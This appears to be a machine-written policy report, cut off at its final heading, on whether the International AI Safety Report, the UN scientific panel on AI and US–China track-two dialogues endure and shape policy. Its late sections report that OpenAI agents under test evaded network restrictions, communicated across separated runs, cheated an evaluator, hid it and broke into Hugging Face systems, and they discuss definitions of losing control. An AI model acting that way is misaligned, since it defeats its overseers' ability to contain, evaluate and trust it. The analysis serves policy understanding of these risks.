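# Do international AI assessments and unofficial US–China dialogues last, and do they influence policy?

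## What these channels are and how their influence can be judged

International channels on AI risk are standing arrangements through which governments, or experts close to them, exchange information about the dangers of advanced AI. Some produce reports, others hold meetings, and a few are little more than an agreed way to reach a counterpart in an emergency. Most are young, and it is hard to know whether they will keep working if the countries and firms that now lead in AI lose their bargaining power, or whether they change decisions at all.

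### Assessments and tracks

A scientific assessment is a report for governments in which appointed experts judge the evidence on a question, usually without recommending policy. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), whose forty experts serve in a personal capacity under a UN General Assembly resolution, published one in July 2026. The panel describes its role as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". It documents where scientists agree and disagree, and leaves member states to choose what measures to take. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the panel's co-chairs declined to make recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise its evidence.

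Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track one talks are official talks between governments. *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (Xu and Sun, 2024) describes one example, the first US–China intergovernmental dialogue on AI, which opened in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Track 1.5 talks are unofficial, but some serving officials take part in a private capacity. NTI's *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained* gives the example of a China–US dialogue on nuclear strategy that ran from 2004 to 2019 and included think-tank experts, retired officials, and active government and military officials. Track two talks are unofficial talks between experts and former officials, who cannot commit their governments. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing run one on AI and national security. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, both sides kept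 it discreet, partly to help the two governments gain the confidence to deal with each other directly.

The line between track two and track 1.5 is blurry in practice. Organisers told the author of Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* that participants on both sides brief their own officials afterwards, and that everyone expects it. A track-two meeting whose members can reach decision-makers is therefore close to track 1.5, and one whose members can't is close to an academic seminar. (Founders Pledge advises philanthropists and has made or advised on grants to several of these dialogues. That is a reason to read its claims with some care, although its account is more sceptical than one might expect from a funder.)

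### Leverage, and why it may fade

Leverage is the power to change another party's behaviour by granting or withholding something it needs. In AI, leverage comes mostly from control over advanced chips, large computing centres and access to the leading models. The UN panel writes of "the coercive power of withdrawing compute support". Few countries have much of this leverage. The panel reports that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and the rest of the world 10%. Several steps in the chip supply chain each depend on a single company with 80% or more of the world market: ASML for the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC for leading-edge production and Nvidia for chip design.

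Diffusion, the spread of AI capabilities to more countries, firms and individuals, may weaken this leverage. Capabilities spread fastest through open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. Developers cannot revoke access after release. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first matched the best open-weight score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days. The leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached first. Raschka adds that companies may have reached it earlier with private models, so the true lag could be longer.

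The lag also seems to be longer for hacking, which security officials probably care about more than a general index. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in mid-2026 that the best open-weight model it had tested trailed by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months in its earlier evaluations. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at 6 to 7 months for a newer model. A few months can matter a good deal, since models from April 2026 alone showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI has recorded.

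So the leverage gained by withholding a model looks short-lived. Withholding chips may give leverage for much longer, because the lithography machines needed to make them can't be downloaded. The UN panel expects governments to restrict access to the most powerful models on national-security grounds, which would make the leverage from withholding models fade more slowly.

### How a channel is supposed to work

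Founders Pledge complains that advocates of unofficial diplomacy talk about "building trust" and "finding common ground" without explaining how either changes what a state does. It offers seven overlapping theories of its own, which mostly describe four mechanisms: shared facts, personal relationships, ideas prepared before governments need them, and practised procedures.

Shared facts matter because governments that cannot see what a rival is doing tend to assume the worst. One state arms out of fear, its rival sees this as a threat and arms too, and both end up less safe although neither meant to attack. Founders Pledge gives an example involving biological weapons. After the Nixon administration renounced them, Soviet officials apparently suspected a ploy. Ken Alibek, a defector from the Soviet programme, recalled that he and his colleagues saw the continuing defensive work at Fort Detrick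 as evidence of a larger offensive effort. The Soviet Union went on to run the largest biological weapons programme in history. More contact between experts might have shown the Soviets that the American work was defensive. A scientific assessment addresses the same problem differently, by giving every government the same evidence.

Nearly every organiser and participant whom Founders Pledge interviewed credited in-person meetings with building personal relationships, and several said that the real progress happens at the bar. Chinese participants often read out prepared statements in the formal sessions and speak more freely outside them. A 2006 psychology meta-analysis found that more contact between groups is associated with less prejudice, with a mean correlation of about −0.2. But Founders Pledge does not rely on this result for its case, because prejudice may not be what divides two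 states and a change in a few individuals may never affect national policy. It seems safer to claim only that people who have met several times know whom to call, even after one of them has left office.

Preparing ideas early is useful because officials rarely have time for problems that aren't yet urgent. Outside experts have time to work through technical obstacles or draft the text of an agreement before a minister asks for it. Founders Pledge calls this a "diplomatic subsidy". Officials can also use the experts to float a proposal and find out whether the other side is interested, without the embarrassment of a formal refusal.

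Practised procedures are meant for emergencies. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Washington and Beijing were moving forward with an incident channel, an agreed line by which one government warns the other of a serious AI incident. A contributor to China-US Focus doubts that such a hotline is worth much, given the problems with earlier Sino-American crisis lines, and expects more from unofficial meetings where experts clarify their terms and run simulations. The two could complement each other, since a line is more likely to work if the people at both ends have rehearsed using it.

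Some of these mechanisms leave more evidence than others. A paragraph that moves from an expert draft into a treaty is easy to find, but a phone call that cleared up a misunderstanding may leave no public record, so people can easily overlook such a call or invent one.

### Haas and epistemic communities

The best-known theory of how experts influence relations between states comes from the political scientist Peter Haas. In 1992 Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge about it. Its members share

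- values, which give them a reason to act;
- beliefs about what causes the problems in their field, and so about which policies would lead to which results;
- standards for weighing and validating evidence;
- a common policy enterprise, meaning a set of practices that they direct at those problems, presumably because they think human welfare will gain.

In this theory, a government faces a technical problem whose outcome depends partly on other governments' actions, and it doesn't know where its own interest lies. It asks experts, and their interpretation of the problem shapes what officials come to see as the national interest. If officials abroad consult members of the same expert community, the two countries' policies are likely to converge. Over time, members of the community gain influence inside ministries and international secretariats, and their view becomes part of how those institutions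 routinely work. Haas concludes that established cooperation may persist even when power is no longer concentrated enough to compel countries to coordinate.

If that is right, a channel can last after whoever built it loses their leverage. But Haas concedes in the same essay that how far states follow the preferences of expert networks still depends strongly on the international distribution of power. John Ikenberry, a contributor to the same issue, studied economists after the Second World War, and Haas concludes from this work that experts could agree only in areas away from the political fight. It is not clear that AI is such an area.

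Later research doesn't settle how much weight to give the concession. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that the idea had not evolved much since the original volume and that most studies kept to groups of scientists and to single cases. A single case can show that governments acted after experts spoke, but it is much weaker evidence that governments would have acted differently if the experts had not spoken.

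It is also unclear whether AI experts form an epistemic community in Haas's sense. The UN panel has a mandate to document disagreements as well as consensus, and its members affirm only broad agreement with their report. Xu and Sun noted in 2024 that most participants in recent track-two dialogues on AI were foreign-policy and military professionals, with few technical experts or people from industry. Such participants may get on well without sharing an account of what makes AI dangerous.

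### Three positions

Some people hold that governments and funders should build channels now, because channels outlast the conditions that produced them. Founders Pledge gives the hypothetical example of an American president who makes progress with a rival state on a dangerous technology, then loses an election to a successor with no interest in talking. The unofficial dialogue continues and takes in some of the officials who lost their jobs, so diplomacy does not have to start over when the presidency changes hands again four years later. The UN panel similarly expects its scientific character to make its findings "resilient to political cycles". There is some evidence that dialogues survive hostility. In September 2026, NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* described an active network of US–China track-two talks while Washington was accusing Chinese companies of copying American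 models and experts gave the coming leaders' meeting little chance of changing the relationship. This does not show that dialogues would survive a loss of American leverage, because the United States still had its leverage at the time.

Others think that talk without bargaining power changes nothing. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* describes a hawkish camp in Washington that believes that China has an incentive to give up very little in direct talks, that long negotiations delay changes to a status quo that suits Beijing in some fields, and that both governments may have reasons to want to talk and do nothing. The hawks have official talks in mind, but their argument applies more strongly to unofficial ones, where nobody at the table can offer a concession or impose consequences for a refusal. Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015) quotes George Shultz,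 a former US Secretary of State, who feared that track two would do harm by getting in the way of official diplomacy and confusing other countries about where the United States stood.

A third view is that channels help only when governments already want a result. The idea of a diplomatic subsidy, which Founders Pledge borrowed from a theory of lobbying, suggests this. In that theory, lobbyists mostly do free work for legislators who already agree with them, which helps the legislators do more but doesn't change their aims. By analogy, experts make an agreement easier to reach for governments that were already willing. In Brookings' *From Geneva AI security and US-China dialogue*, a participant in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue similarly says that the dialogue rests on mutual interest rather than mutual trust and that the wider political relationship constantly hinders it. A little quantitative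 evidence comes from Tobias Böhmelt's study of conflict mediation, which found that official mediation generally works better than unofficial mediation, and that adding unofficial tracks makes official mediation about 1.2 times as effective. Founders Pledge treats the figure as weak evidence because of selection effects. For example, governments may allow more tracks in disputes that they already mean to settle.

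The main disagreement seems to be over whether experts can change what a government wants, or only what it can manage to do. Haas thinks they can change what it wants. Founders Pledge partly agrees, despite the subsidy idea. It thinks the strongest argument for track two is that dialogues alert busy officials to threats they did not know they should worry about. If that happens often, the third view is wrong, and the hawks' view is at least incomplete.

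### Four questions for every case

*Did it continue after political support fell?* A durable channel keeps meeting or publishing, and stays useful, after its sponsors' support or leverage has declined. Only a channel that has lost support, for instance after a change of government, a budget cut or a diplomatic rupture, can provide evidence of durability. Dates of meetings and publications are easy to check, but usefulness is harder to assess because a group can keep meeting for decades out of habit.

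*Did anyone use its output?* Uptake means visible use in a law, a policy, an official agenda, a test or a company's practice. Praise from a minister or attendance by important people doesn't count. A looser standard would let in almost any claim of influence, but this one is somewhat unfair to track-two dialogues, where discretion is part of the method and officials may have good reason not to reveal where an idea came from.

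The evidence is usually weakest on attribution, meaning how far a result is due to the channel and whether it would have happened anyway. Founders Pledge warns that self-promotion makes some of the claims for track two difficult to evaluate. An official's account is stronger evidence than an organiser's, particularly if the official had earlier opposed the idea. Comparisons are stronger still. Haas's special issue compared policymakers in one country over time, and countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not. Most AI channels have no such comparison group.

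*Did the effect depend on one side's leverage?* If a government adopts a testing standard promoted by a country that also controls the supply of chips, it may have found the evidence convincing, or it may have wanted the chips. We can't tell which from the adoption alone, but it would help to see whether the practice survives once the pressure has gone. There is little evidence of that kind from AI yet, because three-quarters of the computing power in the largest known clusters is still in one country. The Cold War scientists' meetings and the climate and ozone assessments have been through much larger changes in political support and power, so this report has to rely more on them for this question.

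## The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is a scientific assessment of the most capable AI systems and their risks. It originated in November 2023, when the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and the countries present agreed to support a shared review of the evidence. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist in Montreal, has chaired it from the start.

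Seventy-five experts produced Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) in about six months, in time for the next summit in Seoul. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had 96 contributors and came out in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. It was already slightly out of date, because the writers had stopped work on 5 December 2024 and OpenAI soon afterwards shared test results for a new model, o3, which did clearly better than earlier models at programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a note asking readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote their risk assessments. He also admitted that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test he had until recently thought out of reach.

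The team then began to publish shorter Key Updates between editions. In the first, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, from October 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explained that a yearly publication is too slow for a field that can change within months or even weeks. The *International AI Safety Report: Second Key Update* (2025) followed in November and covered technical safeguards and risk management. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second full edition in February 2026, shortly before a summit in India.

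### How an edition is made

Governments nominate advisers, but the writers and the chair decide what goes into the text. For the 2026 edition the work went roughly like this:

1. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated one member of an Expert Advisory Panel.
2. Bengio and his advisers planned the edition between February and July 2025 and consulted widely on its scope.
3. A team of just over thirty people, with two lead writers and three chapter leads, drafted the text from evidence published before December 2025.
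4. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts.
5. The panel, a group of senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society then commented on a consolidated draft.
6. The writers and the chair took up the comments they agreed with. Bengio had the final responsibility.

Over 100 experts contributed to the report, but most of them advised or commented, and only about a third wrote it.

Panel members give only technical feedback and do not endorse any policy. A disclaimer states that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or the supporting governments. The report makes no policy recommendations. Most sections on risk end by describing a dilemma for policymakers without resolving it. One such dilemma, in the section on biological weapons, is whether governments should restrict open biological AI tools or support them for their benefits.

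This makes it easy for a government to take part, because a minister can send a nominee without committing the government to act. That probably helps explain how China, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and (until 2026) the United States could all appear on one list. It also means that a country's presence on the list is weak evidence that it will act.

The report does not need unanimous support. In 2024 Bengio and the secretariat tried to reach consensus with the panel, and offered to print the views of any member who still disagreed. Only Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish nominee, had an objection printed. He thought the tone was too negative, and worried that policymakers would conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also regretted that the report left out human rights assessments.

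The secretariat handles the practical work. Most of its staff work at AISI, the British government body that tests advanced models, and the rest at Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal.

### Biological misuse, edition by edition

All the editions cover the risk that AI might help someone make a biological weapon. In May 2024 the experts thought it unclear whether the best systems gave a malicious user more help than existing resources such as the internet. There had been some tests of access to information, but nobody had yet tested, for example, whether models that can interpret images and video would help people troubleshoot practical laboratory work.

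By January 2025 they had more evidence. OpenAI had found that evaluators rated its o1 model's plans above those of experts with PhDs 72% of the time, and had raised its rating of the model's biological risk from low to medium. Bengio and the other experts now took a firmer view, writing that the evidence suggested that AI amplifies weapons risks by helping novices to create or obtain existing weapons and letting experts design more dangerous ones. The claim about novices went somewhat beyond the o1 results. The report acknowledged that OpenAI had not assessed how useful the model was to novices, and that nobody had published a test of novices doing laboratory work under a model's instruction.

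In the October 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues reported that several leading developers had released their newest models with extra safeguards as a precaution. According to the 2026 edition, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all added protections against weapons-related misuse; OpenAI and Anthropic had no definitive evidence that their models were dangerous, but could not rule it out.

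Bengio and colleagues also cite a study in which o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. In another experiment, people did harmless tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon, and a model without the usual safeguards helped them substantially more than the internet alone. Earlier experiments had mostly found small effects or none, but they had few participants and soon became outdated as models improved. Bengio and colleagues still call the overall risk substantially uncertain. A would-be attacker needs equipment, regulated materials and practical skill, and researchers who tried to run a realistic experiment might break the law or a weapons treaty.

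In 21 months, the experts went from not knowing whether AI helped at all to thinking that it probably helps, though nobody can yet measure by how much. This change seems like a reasonable response to the evidence.

Much of that evidence came from the companies themselves. The International AI Safety Report marks references from AI developers with an asterisk, and these are common in the sections on biology. The o1 comparisons came from OpenAI and the experiment on acquiring weapons came from Anthropic, although the virology study did not come from a developer. The companies had also added safeguards, based on their own tests and policies, before the report described them, so it would be a mistake to credit the report with this change, the most important one in company practice that it describes.

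### Losing the United States

The panel for the January 2025 edition included Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce, but the 2026 panel includes nobody from the United States. Bengio has said that the US government commented on earlier drafts and then declined to sign the final version. The Commerce Department has not explained why. Officials may have disliked the content, or the refusal may have been part of a wider retreat from international bodies, since the United States had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement weeks earlier.

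No other country left. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the number of nominating countries at 29, down from 30 the year before, and the remaining 29, including China, are the same in both lists. The first Key Update still counted 30 in October 2025, so the United States probably dropped out in the last few months before publication. (The 2026 edition mentions nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations", which is true but makes the change easy to overlook.)

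The US refusal to sign seems to have done little harm to the report's science. Researchers at Stanford, MIT, Harvard and Princeton still helped to write the 2026 edition, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft still reviewed it. The US government had also given its comments before it refused to sign, so the writers lost little of the technical feedback that a panel member is meant to provide.

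The political damage is harder to estimate. The United States and China both put their names to the 2025 edition, so someone preparing for talks between them could start by treating its description of the evidence as common ground. The 2026 edition has better evidence, but the United States did not put its name to it, and an American official who wants to ignore the report can now point that out.

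Chinese participation may also have fallen, though by less. The developer Zhipu reviewed the 2025 edition but is not listed as a reviewer for 2026. Two Tsinghua professors remained among the senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, remained among the writers. But the best open-weight models are now Chinese, so comments from their developers would be useful.

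The report came out on schedule despite the loss of its most powerful member, the United States. This is some evidence that it can last, but limited evidence, because the United States was never its sponsor. According to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, the British government commissioned the work, and AISI provides operational support. Britain therefore pays at least for its own institute's staff. It is less clear who pays for the writers' time and for Mila's share of the work.

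British support for the report has survived a change of government. A Conservative minister wrote a foreword to the interim report in May 2024, Labour won the general election that July, and Labour ministers wrote forewords to both full editions. AISI also kept hosting the secretariat after changing "Safety" in its name to "Security" in early 2025. But both parties wanted the report to continue, so we cannot infer what would happen if a British government lost interest.

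Mila might be able to take over. One person at Mila worked in the secretariat in 2024, two in January 2025 and five in 2026, compared with nine at AISI. The series has also moved from the British government's website to its own, where updates and future reports will appear, according to the old government page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Someone evidently intends to publish more reports, but an intention is weaker evidence than a team and a publication date, and it is unclear whether work on a third edition has begun. If the series stays annual, that edition should come out in early 2027.

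### Citations and decisions

The report's clearest link to a law is in California. In September 2025 the state enacted SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. In its findings, the legislature credits a working group on frontier AI models, whose June 2025 report cites the International AI Safety Report.

That is an indirect citation, and it is much harder to show that Bengio's report changed the law. Governor Gavin Newsom announced the expert effort in September 2024, when he vetoed an earlier and stricter bill, four months before the report's first full edition came out. The working group drew on many other sources, including the histories of tobacco and energy regulation, and leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. My guess is that California would have passed a fairly similar law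 without Bengio's report.

Influence may have passed more through people than through the citation. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, had belonged to Bengio's writing group since 2024. Tino Cuéllar, who co-led the California group, later gave informal comments on the 2026 edition. Haas's theory predicts this kind of overlap, but the overlap makes it even harder to attribute influence to the international report, because Bommasani would presumably have brought the same knowledge to California without it.

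There is less evidence of the report's influence in Chinese policy. Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, meaning those that come from widespread use across society and the economy. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, also has three groups: risks inherent in the technology, risks from its application, and wider risks that result from its use. The last group resembles systemic risks, and the first overlaps with malfunctions. But the categories are divided differently, and people classifying AI risks could easily arrive at similar lists independently, so the similarity is poor evidence of borrowing without a citation.

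*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) borrows more directly from the report, naming it and proposing its three categories as a framework for the official US–China dialogue. Xiao is a Chinese scholar and deputy director of an international security centre at Tsinghua University. On misuse, Xiao suggests that the two governments could identify protected kinds of critical infrastructure and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. On malfunctions, a joint technical group could compare ways of testing models and reporting incidents. Xiao thinks systemic risks such as job losses may be the least politically sensitive, and so the easiest area for both sides to show goodwill.

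Xiao narrows the first category, malicious use. Bengio and colleagues include attackers linked to states, whereas Xiao limits the category to misuse by "nonstate actors". That leaves out much of what the two governments suspect each other of doing. The narrower category is probably sensible for an opening agenda, and it shows the advantage of a neutral classification, which each side can adapt without having to accept the other's proposal. Still, this is one scholar's suggestion. It would count as uptake if the categories appeared on the agenda of an official meeting.

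Other references to the report show only that it has circulated. In June 2026 Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources updated a web page that summarises the 2026 edition and names the Australian panel member. The page helps officials find the report, but it isn't evidence that any of them changed their minds. Each edition has also featured at an international summit, which is weak evidence of influence because the experts wrote it for those summits.

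The report's most widely spread idea may be the "evidence dilemma", in which officials who act early may choose the wrong measures, while those who wait for proof may act too late. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) says the UN's scientific panel described much the same problem in July 2026. Bengio co-chairs that panel too, so the overlap is unsurprising. If the report series ended, some of its thinking would continue in the panel's work.

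The report has been cited several times, but no decision would clearly have gone the other way without it. It may still have had an effect, since an official who dropped a bad idea after reading the section on biological weapons would leave no record of it. The people who run the series could make such effects easier to find, for example by asking panel members a year after publication which decisions their governments had used the report for.

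### Criticisms and replies

The oldest complaint about the report concerns its scope, which has changed between editions. After the interim report, Bengio said he wanted more on the environment and on the global "AI divide" that keeps many people from sharing in the benefits. The first full edition had sections on the environment, the divide in AI research, bias, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and left out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright.

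Bengio and colleagues reply that a careful review is most valuable for frontier risks, because the science there is least developed, and that the UN panel can cover the broader questions. I find the first argument more convincing, because the UN panel had not yet published anything when the 2026 edition came out. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister whose government hosted the 2026 summit, wrote in a foreword to that edition that for India and the Global South, safety is closely tied to inclusion and fair access to computing power. A narrower report may matter less to governments like his, even if it is better science.

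As chair, Bengio has great influence over the text, and he has warned publicly for years that AI could cause a catastrophe. People who think those warnings exaggerated might also object that he favours experts who agree with him, but the contributor lists don't really support this. The writers for 2026 included Sayash Kapoor, and the senior advisers included Arvind Narayanan, both well known for their scepticism about forecasts of superintelligence. The section on loss of control includes the views of experts who think human extinction plausible and of others who think AI will never have the necessary capabilities.

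The objection is stronger about geography. Nearly all the writers in 2026 worked at institutions in Europe or North America, and Ng of Concordia AI was the main exception. Reviewers from Kenya or Brazil can correct a draft, but the writers usually decide what it is about.

Speed remains a problem even with the Key Updates. AISI recorded jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, only two months after the second edition. That edition's judgement was that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control. By September Xiao could cite an incident in which an OpenAI agent had reportedly escaped during a test into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. This falls well short of what Bengio and colleagues mean by loss of control, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. But an official who read the news that month would have wanted to know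 whether the February judgement still held, and a yearly report can't provide an answer that quickly.

Bengio responds to concerns about the report's reliance on Britain by saying that the government agreed from the beginning that the scientists should have complete independence. Nothing in the published editions suggests that it broke this promise. The greater danger is that Britain might stop funding the report, and Mila's growing role only partly reduces that risk.

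The International AI Safety Report may depend even more on the companies. It notes that developers have reasons to withhold important information, that some test results on biological risks stay secret because they are sensitive, and that governments classify much of the rest. Neither Bengio nor the British government can make a company publish anything. If the strongest models stay inside the companies, future editions will have less evidence to draw on, whichever governments sign them. Open-weight models partly make up for this, because as capabilities spread, they provide evidence that no company or government can withhold.

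## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does much the same job as the International AI Safety Report, and Yoshua Bengio has a leading role in both. The main difference is legal, in that a UN General Assembly resolution created the panel, while Britain commissioned the report. If a legal mandate makes a channel last longer, the panel should be more durable than the report.

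World leaders agreed to create the panel in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, on the recommendation of a group of experts advising the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres. The General Assembly settled the terms almost a year later, adopting resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. The resolution set up both the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's forty experts assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI once a year and can publish "thematic briefs" in between. The Dialogue is a meeting where all 193 member states discuss policy, ideally drawing on the panel's findings. Neither body may deal with military AI, which excludes much of what the United States and China fear from each other.

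Negotiators argued most about the panel's independence from governments. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The panel's independence from technology companies was much less controversial.

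### Forty members and a vote

Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports more than 2,600 candidates. The ITU (the UN's telecommunications agency), UNESCO and the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed them, according to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Approves 40-Member AI Panel Over U.S. Objection*. Guterres then recommended forty people from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Their terms run until February 2029. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

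The General Assembly would normally have approved such a list without a vote, but the United States asked for one. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2 on 12 February 2026, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, citing that member's links to a state-owned bank. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

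The American representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She urged the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than regulate or stifle technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

The United States had not forced a vote six months earlier, when the Assembly created the panel, although it was willing to stand alone that day. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* shows that at the same meeting the United States demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it. So the American position on the panel probably hardened between August and February, which is also about when the US government declined to sign the second edition of the International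 AI Safety Report. That looks more like a general change of policy than a judgement on these forty people.

### The preliminary report

The panel had to publish something before the first Global Dialogue in July 2026. At the launch on 1 July, according to a United Nations transcript, Ressa said that the members had written their preliminary report in about a month and a half. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers seven domains in it:

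- AI science and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, infrastructure and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management and governance

Much of what the panel writes about the most advanced systems overlaps with the International AI Safety Report, which it cites repeatedly. Capabilities are improving fast. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions that experts designed to be too hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the data that companies choose to share. Nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems.

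The panel also covers subjects that the 2026 safety report left out or treated briefly. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, but Danish data show almost no effect on jobs or wages. The panel takes this as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions, although the American figure covers only young workers. It also reports that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the main discussions about governing AI.

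The panel has less to offer on policy, and does not yet show ministers which rules reduce harm. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to voluntary company commitments, and found that users rarely measure whether these instruments work.

The panel makes no recommendations because its co-chairs think they would politicise the evidence, a view that comes partly from the experience of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments approve the summaries of IPCC reports line by line. Bengio told reporters that people who had seen these negotiations had advised the panel to keep science and policy apart, because the truth gets distorted when it mixes with what people want. Ressa thought that avoiding recommendations also made the report usable in both Washington and Beijing. A reporter objected that the IPCC had spent years explaining the science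 and it hadn't worked. Bengio replied that the Global Dialogue has the political mandate, and that members can argue for policies outside the panel, as he and Ressa both do.

The panel sometimes comes close to recommending policy. It writes that AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision, are "a step change that demands action", and calls a UN-based platform for talks with developers "one promising option". Neither statement is formally a recommendation, but a government that already suspects the UN of overreach could easily read them as recommendations.

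### The brief on the Hugging Face break-in

In July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI named the environment, child safety and governance instruments as likely subjects for its first briefs. Then OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the panel wrote about that instead. It published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly.

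Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into some systems at both companies. They did all this without step-by-step human direction.

In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio said researchers had warned for years about three conditions for a loss of control. An AI system must have a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), be capable enough to pursue it, and work in surroundings that do not stop it. He said all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The panel argues only that stopping the agents involved does not prove that people could stop more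 capable ones. It does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is. It describes how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage dangerous systems, for example by reporting incidents and submitting to independent scrutiny, but makes no recommendations.

The panel defines loss of control as the point at which people can no longer reliably steer, limit or shut down an autonomous AI system. The International AI Safety Report uses a stricter definition, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. Bengio helped lead both documents, and officials who read them in the same year could conclude that the experts had become more worried, when the difference is partly due to the change in definition.

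Is two months long enough to assess an event like this? For establishing what happened it probably is, as long as somebody else has already investigated. The panel drew on disclosures by both companies and on an August report by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. That let it work quickly, but it also means that the panel would probably have missed anything that the companies and METR had missed or withheld. It labelled the brief an "advance unedited version" and promised to keep old versions available when it revises the text, which seems like a good way to publish early. (The press release prints nearly the same sentence twice in one quotation, so the hurry was real.)

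Interpreting an event within two months is harder. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the panel got this wrong and that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. They see harmful shortcuts as the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforces norms weakly. They would therefore start from the company's legal liability, which the panel discusses but treats as difficult to apply. They also object to the panel's language. The panel states that words like "cheat" are shorthand and do not imply a humanlike mind, but it then writes that some agents "willingly" risked their reward to benefit the group.

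The complaint about language seems right, at least for that passage. The two sides disagree less on the larger question than they appear to, because an agent that pursues its goal by means its developer forbade is roughly what researchers mean by a misaligned one, and the developer can still be to blame for it. The panel itself says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity was neglected. But the emphasis matters for policy, because a government that thinks the problem lies in how companies train models will pay for research, while one that thinks the problem is negligence will change the law on damages. The panel's job includes documenting disagreement among experts, so a revised brief could describe this one.

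### Doubts about independence

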